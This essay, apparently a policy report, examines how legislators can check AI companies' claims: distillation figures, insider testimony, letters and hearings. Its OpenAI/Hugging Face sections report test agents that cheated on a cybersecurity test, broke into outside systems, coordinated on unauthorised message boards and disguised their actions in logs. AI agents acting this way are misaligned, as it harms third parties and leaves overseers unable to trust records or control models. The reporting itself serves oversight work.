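Anthropic published new figures on September 10, in the same misuse report that described the suspicious biology research. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic now attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at almost 3 million a day. It also reported more than 12 million "distillation attacks" by DeepSeek over 14 days in July.

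Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, reportedly cited over 160 million exchanges from 24,000 accounts. The table compares these figures with Anthropic's, and its last column divides exchanges by accounts to make mismatched numbers easier to spot.

| Source of the figure | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
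|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Anthropic's letter, June 2026: Alibaba | 28.8 million | about 25,000 | about 1,150 |
| Anthropic, September 2026: Alibaba | over 151 million | over 3,500 | about 43,000 |
| Senator Kim, December 2026, as reported | over 160 million | 24,000 | about 6,700 |

Kim gives the same number of accounts as Anthropic's February post, but exactly ten times as many exchanges. The simplest explanation is that someone added a zero by mistake when copying from the post, which puts "over 16 million exchanges" and "approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts" in a single sentence.

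He or his staff may instead have combined different reports. If each of DeepSeek's "attacks" was one exchange, the September figures for Alibaba and DeepSeek add up to 163 million, which is also "over 160 million". But the account number would then come from February and describe different companies. In either case, the two numbers do not belong together.

The mistake may not have been Kim's, since transcription software and reporters can easily get a spoken number wrong. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, warned that software had generated the transcript and that readers should check the video before quoting from it.

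Whoever made the error, it did not exaggerate the total that Anthropic was alleging by then, since the February and September figures add up to about 180 million exchanges. But Kim's version would mislead a senator who wants to know how large one campaign was or how many accounts a lab failed to notice.

Anthropic's own figures for Alibaba are also hard to reconcile. The June letter covered 45 days and about 25,000 accounts. The September report covered three months, including more than a month of the same period. It gave five times as many exchanges but only about a seventh as many accounts. Anthropic may have described two separate operations or changed how it grouped accounts, but a legislator who had only the totals could not tell which. Exame reports that the accounts in the September count shared one fixed prompt, which Anthropic used to attribute them to a single coordinated effort.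 If the June count used a looser test, it could have included many accounts that the September count left out.

Huang could not resolve this because Nvidia has no access to Claude's logs. He reportedly told Kim that questions about the exchanges were for Anthropic. The committee had called him to a hearing on export controls, which dealt mainly with Nvidia chips smuggled into China.

The senators were far better prepared on the smuggling. Huang had long denied it, and he now admitted it in public for the first time, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Warren pointed out that the smuggling was front-page news when he gave his earlier assurances. Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter, and senators called for subpoenas to its board.

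The senators could press Nvidia's Jensen Huang because chips leave evidence in many places, including customers' data centres and the files of government investigators. A reporter can find a chip in Shanghai that should not be there. The traces of distillation are mostly in Anthropic's logs and the accused companies' training data, which outsiders cannot see. The senators also had a reason to doubt Nvidia, whose past denials had been discredited, while Anthropic came to them as the injured party.

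### Who else has evidence

The victims of the espionage campaign have the best independent evidence. An organisation's own network records can show whether someone broke in, when, and what they took, independently of what Claude reported. Since Anthropic notified the affected organisations, it could tell a committee whom to ask. Companies often prefer to keep a break-in quiet because it embarrasses them and may lead to lawsuits, but members could have offered to hear them in a closed session. Even two or three victims could have confirmed that the attacks were real, although they might not have been able to tell who was behind them or how much of the work an AI model did.

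Anthropic itself is the victim in most of the distillation cases, so Congress has no separate injured party to ask. But in its September report, Anthropic also claimed that Moonshot had silently passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's own model, Kimi, and that DeepSeek had used a similar tactic. Exame reports that some of the exchanges contained sensitive information from individuals and large multinational companies. A Kimi customer with a record of its own questions could compare them with what reached Anthropic. A few exact matches would be strong evidence, and Congress would not have to trust Anthropic's method of identifying accounts.

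Other AI companies could help with both cases. A lab that received the GTG-1002 indicators could search its own logs for the same network addresses or habits. A match would mean that a second company had seen the group independently, but finding nothing would prove little, since the attackers might have used only Claude. At the December 2025 hearing, Thanedar asked the witnesses about renewing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share data on threats with one another and the government. He warned that the law would expire at the end of January. Coates called renewal critical and Hansen supported it. Such sharing makes a second company more likely to recognise an attacker, but members of Congress learn of it only if they ask.

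Account records are more useful for checking claims of distillation. Anthropic identified the labs in February from network addresses, payment patterns and data about individual researchers, according to VPN Central. Payment companies and internet providers hold their own copies of some of these records, so an investigator could check whether the same card or network address connects hundreds of accounts. But Chinese users also reached Claude through proxy services that resell access, and the payments for those accounts may lead only to the reseller. The investigator would then need the reseller's customer list to connect the accounts to a lab.

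Intelligence agencies may be able to observe a foreign hacking group's communications or earlier operations, so they are the best check on the attribution of the espionage campaign to China. Graham said Anthropic had coordinated with the authorities, but no agency testified at the hearing, and he did not claim that any had confirmed his conclusion. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that he hoped to question CISA officials soon, though mainly about how staff cuts had affected their work.

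The agencies have said more about distillation. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA issued an alert that named six Chinese companies, including the four that Anthropic had accused, Exame reports. They said these companies had systematically mined American models since 2024, including Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. This is the best outside support for Anthropic's accusations, and it covers more models than Anthropic could have monitored. If the agencies intercepted messages or spoke to insiders, they confirmed the accusation independently, but if they relied on what the labs had told them, the alert only repeated the labs' evidence with the government's endorsement. A committee with the right clearances could ask the agencies where they got their information.

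The alert also does not confirm any of the totals Anthropic gave the senators. To check the 28.8 million figure, someone would have to examine Anthropic's logs and its rule for deciding which accounts belonged to Alibaba.

The logs would still not prove that anyone had trained a model on the answers. That evidence is in the accused companies' training data, and Congress has little power to make a Chinese company hand it over. Outsiders can look for phrases or patterns in a Qwen model's output that resemble Claude's, but the internet contains a lot of text that Claude wrote, and a model could learn them from that text without any fraudulent accounts. The accounts' shared prompt is better evidence of intent, because Anthropic found that its purpose was to extract Claude's chain of reasoning. A company that wants to train a rival model has an obvious use for millions of worked answers, which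 an ordinary customer rarely needs.

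## What do former employees and demands for documents bring out?

Congress can learn more than a company volunteers by questioning people who have worked there or by demanding its records. It has tried both with OpenAI. Former insiders gave senators specific complaints about the company's security and testing, mostly from memory. When lawmakers sent letters demanding records, the company pointed mainly to material that was already public. By early October 2026, there was no sign of a congressional subpoena.

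### The insiders' hearing of 2024

The Senate subcommittee that had heard from Amodei in 2023 questioned four former insiders on September 17, 2024, with no witness representing OpenAI. William Saunders had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, and Helen Toner had served on its board. Margaret Mitchell had worked at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked at Meta.

Saunders made the most specific claim, saying that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He was relying on memory. OpenAI could probably check his claim, because security teams normally record the weaknesses they find and fix, but outsiders could not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former employee, had also complained to OpenAI's board about weak security, and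 the company disputed much of what he later said about its work. His complaint gives Saunders's claim some support but does not establish that the particular weaknesses existed.

Saunders also said that OpenAI's newest model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had reported the same thing in the model's system card five days earlier. Saunders added that the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing and might miss dangerous abilities in later models. That was his own judgement, and a senator would have needed OpenAI's test schedules and internal messages to assess it.

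His account of the team that had worked on controlling future AI systems was easier to confirm. He told the senators that the team no longer existed, and that its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. The team's closure was already public knowledge, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, had publicly complained about a shortage of computing power when he left that May.

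Toner testified that a company's internal guardrails are fragile when money is at stake. She was on the OpenAI board that dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and she lost her seat when he returned days later. A law firm then reviewed the dismissal and, according to OpenAI's summary, found that concerns about product safety had not caused the board's decision. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders cannot compare it with Toner's account.

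The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight body. The change may have been useful, but it did not address Saunders's claims about past security.

### Why insiders seldom bring proof

Confidentiality agreements normally forbid employees to take internal documents with them, which is one reason so much of this testimony comes from memory. OpenAI also used to ask departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused. OpenAI dropped the practice in May of that year, after journalists exposed it.

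Current employees have more to lose than former ones. Dugan reported in The Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and had gone beyond what the company allowed.

A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date. When Kokotajlo testified to the Senate on September 30, 2026, he had been away from OpenAI for about two years and could not describe its latest failures from experience. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, he spoke mainly about a future in which AI systems build their own successors with less and less human supervision. He may well be right, but his years at OpenAI give that prediction only limited support.

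Some insiders also leave after a quarrel, and a company can use that to discredit them. A grievance may make a witness exaggerate, but it may equally come from the problem the witness is describing. Saunders's motives don't affect whether his claim about access controls is true, so they matter much less than whether anyone else can confirm it.

In a letter to Altman, Blumenthal (2026) quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looked like a big warning shot from outside, but that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Evidence for this came out within weeks. Outside reviewers reported that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and OpenAI itself referred to earlier "training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". The employee did not say how many incidents there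 had been, and the number is still unknown.

Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and a careless model test may not break any law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of this gap. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it with colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It would bar companies from punishing current or former workers for reporting AI security weaknesses or violations, including to Congress, and from using contracts to waive that protection. The bill does not appear to have become law. *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (Mother Jones, September 2026) reported that most proposed AI bills had not reached a committee vote.

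Protection from retaliation would make it safer for witnesses to talk, but they still couldn't describe parts of the company they never saw. Congress needs records to learn about those parts.

### What OpenAI published about Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and code, announced on July 16, 2026, that someone had broken into its systems and that it suspected an AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had done it. Unlike Anthropic, which in the espionage case had told the public about an attack by foreigners on other organisations, OpenAI had to explain its own failure after the victim had already disclosed the break-in.

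OpenAI described the incident at a security conference on August 6 and published a longer report on August 26. On the same day, METR published an independent assessment done with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, and that METR accepted no payment for the work.

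METR's president, Chris Painter, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, he said. They had been looking for ways to cheat on the test, and Painter called the attack an "offshoot" of that more ambitious effort.

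An outside review that produces numbers like these is much better evidence than Anthropic gave the Senate in 2023. But Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote in a letter to Altman that the reviewers could investigate only the period from June 26 to July 13 and did not have all the models' output. MeriTalk reports that METR mainly examined July 7 to July 13. Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, described the limit as a single week of data. OpenAI may have opened its records from June 26 while the reviewers concentrated on the final week, but the three accounts are not enough to confirm this.

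The assessment's dates exclude the agents' use of message boards in May and a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after July 13. METR also did not examine how OpenAI had conducted its investigation or determine when the company first knew that its agents were misbehaving.

The three reviewers also had too much to read. Each would have needed to read nearly 3,900 messages and files a day to finish just the message board in six days. They used AI to help with the analysis and warned that they could not rule out errors in it.

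Some of the records were also false. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised what it had done, for example by making it look as though it had run a different command. METR described the disguises it found as small-scale. Still, a legislator cannot assume that a company's logs are accurate, even if the company has handed over all of them unaltered.

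### Letters without a subpoena

House members wrote to OpenAI first. On August 3, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked the company for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). A week later, Ramirez joined Casar and 27 other members in a much more detailed request.

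In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), they asked OpenAI to publicly release its logs of the incident and to answer 23 questions by August 24. Many of the questions were about facts that could be checked, such as when the agents first got onto the internet, how often models had done so without permission, and what instructions and scoring rules the models had received. In the last question, they asked what OpenAI still did not know.

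The 29 members asked for the logs to be made public, which gave the company an easy reason to refuse, because detailed records of an attack could help other attackers and might contain Hugging Face's private data. The company would have found it harder to refuse a request to show the logs to a committee in confidence. The members were also writing as individuals and had no power to compel an answer.

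OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after the deadline. According to Casar's second letter, dated September 2, the company referred the members to its conference talk, its blog post, the METR and Redwood assessments, and technical reports from Hugging Face and another firm, JFrog. Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs, and that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publishing them. Mother Jones, however, wrote that OpenAI provided some of the logs. Casar's account is probably more reliable, because he received the reply and described it in detail.

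He listed nine groups of questions that OpenAI had left unanswered, including:

- how many times its models had reached the internet from a test or training environment without permission
- whether earlier tests had involved disconnected monitoring systems, as press reports claimed
- how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety policy, and whether the safeguards that this required were in place
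- whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident
- what had become of the data the models took

OpenAI could have answered several of these questions with a number, a date or a yes or no, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Casar asked for full answers by September 15.

The letters drew attention to facts scattered across several reports. Casar noted that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that the tests continued both times. But he found this in material already published, and it was the Senate that asked who had decided to continue.

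### Hawley's inquiry

Senator Josh Hawley now chaired a homeland security subcommittee responsible for disaster management. On September 9, he sent Altman a six-page letter opening an investigation. Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported that the letter contained 16 questions and set a deadline of October 1.

Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". According to MeriTalk, he was especially concerned about what OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model". This model was involved in 95 percent of the agents' attack activity. The outside reviewers could describe what it had done, but they could not test whether it would do the same again because they had no way to query it.

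He also called OpenAI "reckless" for letting the tests continue when, in his view, it knew that the agents were misbehaving. METR's assessment does not establish what the company knew. Its systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but employees may not have read the alerts or may have taken them for false alarms. The messages and incident records that Hawley requested could show what the company knew.

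According to MeriTalk, the other records he wanted included source code, internal policies, logs and the agreements that governed the outside reviewers' work. Those agreements would show whether and how OpenAI had limited the review. They would also be much easier for a senator to understand than thousands of transcripts.

Blumenthal sent his own letter the same day, with a deadline of September 24. He asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested and whether they had received unrestricted access to the prompt logs for the whole operation. In 2023, he had accepted Anthropic's biology study without asking for any figures. He probably asked how far outsiders could check the company's account this time because he had learned from METR's report what was missing.

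Researchers outside OpenAI had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and Blumenthal also asked how the company had failed to notice them. The researchers had suggested that OpenAI knew about the site by June, so he asked when it had learned that its agents might have used other sites too, and why it had not disclosed this. He also asked when the Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

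On September 10, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information they could use to assess the safety and risks of OpenAI's models, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. 界面新闻's *美国参议员致信OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he asked about monitoring, cyberattack ability and the validity of tests for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Van Hollen's request is more practical than asking for public logs because an agency can keep technical details secret and has staff who can understand them, though Congress would depend on the agency to report its findings.

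OpenAI responded to both senators with a single statement to the press, in which a spokesman said the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. He did not say whether OpenAI would hand over the redacted details or open its models to the agencies.

Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Blumenthal had asked in his letter for a list of all such incidents, and the reply was due at about the same time. But the disclosure followed OpenAI's own review of its models' behaviour, so the letter may have had nothing to do with it.

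### A hearing without the company

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, the day before his deadline. He said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived on Friday, five days before the hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). That is short notice for a chief executive, but nobody else from the company testified either. Its spokesperson said it had held "dozens of meetings" with members of both parties in recent weeks, but there is no public record of what OpenAI said in them.

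The five witnesses took an oath. Besides Painter and Kokotajlo, they were Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Paul Ohm, a law professor; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm. Painter was the only one who could speak for the team that had examined the agents' transcripts inside OpenAI. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed AI systems do. But he could not say why OpenAI had let the tests continue, because METR had not investigated that.

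Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that companies might never report many of these incidents. Krishnan (2026) wrote in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that several members supported Painter's call for more public disclosure, but that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

Hawley used the hearing mainly to argue that AI companies should pay for the damage their agents cause. He had described a bill that would require this in a newspaper the day before. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he did not take a position on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Such a law would produce evidence only after someone had been harmed, but it might eventually produce more than his letter, since people who sue a company can usually demand its documents in court.

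A future committee that demands logs might obtain every record of an incident and still be unable to learn from them why the agents acted as they did. Hobbhahn raised this difficulty when Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked him how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form that people cannot clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in language they did not fully understand. Blumenthal's letter had also noted that OpenAI described Astra as "less monitorable" than earlier models.

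Neither Hawley nor OpenAI appears to have announced what, if anything, the company handed over by October 1. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena that week. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information.

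Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI labs, and that attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, were seeking information about the Hugging Face attack. Any of these investigators might obtain the logs before Congress does, but what they collect may stay confidential for years.

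### Sworn answers in New York

The New York City Council questioned AI companies on October 5, 2026, while considering local bills. The hearing was not part of any congressional inquiry, but it is a useful comparison because the council had threatened to compel the companies to attend.

Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath. Meta had agreed to come in late September. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters the other three agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even though the city had issued a subpoena. dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) also reported the company's absence.

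Menin asked the company witnesses to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe, and none did. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said, "I don't know." She added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answers "troubling at best".

Dwyer's answer was probably honest, since nobody can reliably calculate such a number. But the size of the risk matters to legislators, who might accept a much longer delay in AI development to avoid a 20 percent chance of catastrophe than a 1 percent chance. The companies could have given a range and explained their uncertainty, or said what evidence would change their minds. Amodei had also spoken to the Senate of "a substantial risk" without giving a number, so on this point the council learned no more by using an oath and the threat of a subpoena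 than Congress had by inviting witnesses.

The former employees were more willing to make definite claims. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September, testified that humanity would "more likely than not" lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in human extinction. His claim puts the chance of losing control above 50 percent, but it is a forecast about the whole industry, and his time at two labs does not make it checkable. He could speak with more authority about what he had seen there, such as any tests that managers cut short or warnings they overruled.

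The council also asked about the researchers OpenAI had reportedly fired. Dwyer said that she had not been involved and did not know whether they had lost their jobs for sharing information, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. OpenAI had chosen a witness who could describe its policies but not any decision about the researchers, which shows the weakness of ordering a company to send a witness without naming the person or the papers required.

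No one from OpenAI came to the Senate at Hawley's invitation, but five days later the threat of a subpoena brought one of its managers to testify under oath in New York, where officials could question her in public about safety and the firings. She answered "I don't know" and gave the council no figure for the risk and, as far as the press reported, no internal document.

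## How far should an unpublished finding be believed?

An unpublished warning from an AI company should usually raise a listener's estimate of the danger, but only a little. The company might issue the same warning even if the danger were not real, because it stands to gain or because it misread a weak experiment. Legislators can still act on such a warning if the measure imposes little burden or would produce better evidence.

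### Reasons to believe it

In 2023 Anthropic kept the details of its biology study secret because they were sensitive, but thought it important to share the main conclusions. It also wanted new, impartial third parties to carry out national security evaluations, with safeguards for sensitive information, which would mean the public did not always have to rely on the company's word.

Some biosecurity researchers outside the labs defend secrecy too. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) attacked the evidence that language models could help bioterrorists. An employee of SecureBio replied in the comments that biosecurity researchers commonly hold evidence they consider too dangerous to share, such as realistic ways for a non-expert to recreate a past pandemic virus. Outsiders who judge these researchers only by their publications will underestimate their reasons.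 But the employee conceded that a researcher who has misinterpreted a secret example is still wrong. Secrecy makes such a mistake harder to find, because fewer people can look for it.

A second argument is that if proof means an actual attack, it comes too late to prevent one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after nine successful launches had made engineers too confident to heed safety warnings. The paper also cites early research on the ozone layer, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, leading people to check.

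An AI company is often the only party able to test its model without safeguards. A legislator who ignored every finding that outsiders had not replicated would ignore nearly all early evidence. But the company decides who gets access, so this reason for considering unreplicated findings weakens the longer the company keeps qualified outsiders from testing the model.

A company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its interests. Tobacco and oil companies, by contrast, played down harms that their own research had revealed. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* compares AI companies' influence on safety research with the tobacco industry's influence on medicine, but acknowledges that the analogy is limited because some leading figures in AI themselves draw attention to the risks.

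Some of these warnings have come with a sacrifice. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A sacrifice like this is good evidence that the company believes its warning, but a sincere company can still be wrong. Asking for regulation is weaker evidence, because the company risks little when no law is likely to pass. Amodei's requests in 2023 were fairly safe for that reason. By late November 2026, Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely, so the same request was riskier for Anthropic.

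### What the companies stand to gain

On September 27, 2026, the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* asked what the two companies had to gain from their warnings. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment research firm PitchBook, thought they wanted to please investors before selling shares to the public, and to prepare for a change in political mood after the midterms. He said the largest labs could build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest choice.

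A lab's warning about the dangers of its models can also advertise their abilities. If a model can help make a biological weapon, a drug company may reasonably expect it to help design a medicine. This gives the lab a reason to describe its models as dangerously capable, though the description may still be accurate.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that warnings about threats to human existence take attention away from present dangers, such as the military use of AI. If she is right, a lab gains more from warning about a future catastrophe than from admitting its own recent failure, so an admission of failure deserves more belief.

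Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, complained that the companies wanted to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, instead of asking for more oversight from the government agency equipped to do the work. The complaint is only partly fair to Anthropic, since Logan Graham had recommended permanent authority for CAISI in his written answer to the House. In November, Amodei also asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt a model's development. Stosz has an interest himself, because he now works at Transluce, which tests models for the large labs.

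Critics disagree about whether the companies exaggerate the danger. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for calls to slow AI development, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed with Trump that there had been too much alarm. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, believes the danger is real and that the companies' talk uses up the political will to address it. A self-interested company might therefore issue warnings whether or not the danger is real, so readers cannot tell from its interests alone whether a warning is true.

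In reply, the companies told the Associated Press that their actions supported their words. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois said her company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves."

Anthropic has a good answer to the charge that it invented its concern for the 2026 share sale, because Amodei had said much the same to the Senate in 2023. He also kept warning after the sale, in a November essay that appeared two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when the company no longer needed to attract buyers for the offering. But Anthropic had investors and competitors in 2023 too. OpenAI probably gave something up by pausing, though the pause followed months of incidents involving its agents, so the company may have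 had little choice.

Which laws a company supports is better evidence of its interests than whether it wants regulation. Amodei's November proposals included risk assessments, outside evaluators at AI companies, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a developer could use its latest models to train new ones. All of these would burden Anthropic. He also backed three bills to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which would mainly burden Nvidia, equipment makers and Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

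Rules on open models, which anyone can download and modify, would also mainly affect other companies. In its 2023 post on the biology study, Anthropic said it suspected that attackers could extract harmful abilities from such models, and urged people to prepare for the release of models that nobody had tested for these threats. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from limits on open ones. It may still be right about the danger, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

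The sceptics have business interests too. According to Casper and colleagues, a prominent 2024 statement on evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 signatories had ties to for-profit companies. If legislators discount Anthropic's warning because of its business interests, they should be equally sceptical of reassurance from people who would profit from lighter rules.

### The critics of the evidence

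1a3orn mainly criticized a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that advised against releasing some highly capable models openly. After following the paper's citations on biological risk, 1a3orn concluded that Anthropic's statements were the best evidence cited, even though they rested on data that nobody outside the company could see. This slightly overstates the secrecy, since Gryphon Scientific's experts had done much of the testing and Anthropic said it had briefed officials.

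1a3orn's critique argues that a model makes biological weapons easier to build only if it supplies information that people cannot easily get elsewhere and a lack of information is a serious obstacle. 1a3orn draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, where the main difficulty is probably getting refined uranium. If knowledge were only 0.1 percent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, even a perfectly informed chatbot could remove no more than that 0.1 percent.

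1a3orn complained that Anthropic had disclosed no comparison that would test the first condition and asked whether an attacker who also had textbooks and scientific journals would gain anything from the model. 1a3orn accepted that the company's statements were "more than zero evidence" but did not consider them a sound basis for policy.

Several commenters answered that the policy paper was about future models, so the weakness of existing ones was irrelevant. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to that difference, but replied that the paper also called for some policies to start soon. The same exchange applies to Amodei's testimony, in which he used a weak finding about the present to support a much larger claim about the future.

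By September 2024, specialists in weapons control were also objecting to press coverage of the subject. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the headlines made it seem that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of any malicious person.

Three months later, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published studies. It concluded that the language models of the time gave no meaningful help in planning an attack beyond what the internet offered, and that research on the question was immature and often speculative.

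The reviewers' conclusion goes somewhat further than the studies allow. The RAND and OpenAI studies tested 45 and 100 people, and trials of that size can easily miss a moderate effect. Some of the reviewers also worked for Cohere and Mistral, two AI developers that strict rules might affect. Still, the reviewers identified the studies they relied on, so readers can see where they may have gone too far, which readers of Amodei's testimony cannot do.

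Gryphon Scientific, which worked on Anthropic's 2023 study, was also involved in three of the four experiments that Peppin and colleagues compared, so the four are less independent than they look. But two of those three, the RAND and OpenAI studies, did not produce alarming results, so hiring Gryphon did not guarantee one.

### Which facts are dangerous to publish?

The argument for secrecy is convincing for the technical content of a test. An attacker could learn something from the questions, the correct answers, the steps a model completed, or the methods testers used to get around its refusals. Even a list of the hardest questions could show an attacker where to concentrate.

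Knowing the number of questions, the size of a comparison group, or the graders' qualifications seems unlikely to help an attacker. Peppin and colleagues' comparison shows that RAND and OpenAI both disclosed how many people they had tested and described those people's expertise. For the 2024 test of Claude 3, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not specify the number of participants or their expertise, and the reviewers could not tell whether the result was statistically significant.

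Publishing pass rates requires more care, because a rate for each step could show attackers where a model is most useful, and a rate for each named model could help them choose one. An average over several dozen unnamed tasks reveals much less. By 2026, Anthropic was publishing average scores for biologists who planned a catastrophic scenario with and without Claude, which suggests that it no longer considered such figures too dangerous to publish.

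Researchers can publish an estimate of the overall risk without explaining how to carry out an attack. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates annual deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers and gives a 5th to 95th percentile range. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed it and arrived at similar middle estimates, though all of them were very uncertain. Readers may reject the paper's assumptions, but they can see how sure its author was, which they couldn't tell from Amodei's phrase "substantial risk".

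A public warning can be hazardous too. According to one paper that 1a3orn discusses, more people may attempt dangerous laboratory work if AI makes it seem easier. A dramatic warning could create that impression more readily than disclosing the size of a study's control group could.

Details that are harmless to publish, such as whether the study had a control group or whether graders knew which answers came from the model, are often the ones most likely to expose a weak study. When a company leaves them out, legislators should be less confident in the finding, even if they have no reason to think the company is dishonest.

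In the discussion of the critique, 1a3orn proposed a stricter standard for any organisation that wants laws passed on the basis of secret information. The organisation should be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning and funding, explain how its claim could turn out to be false, and pay trusted opponents to examine it. This standard is reasonable for a company that wants Congress to ban a competitor's product, but too strict for someone who only wants Congress to look into a danger.

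### How much should a warning change a legislator's mind?

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the difference between a warning and a check easier to see. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a particular danger is real. She believes that the company would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. After the warning, her estimate should be:

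P(danger | warning) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

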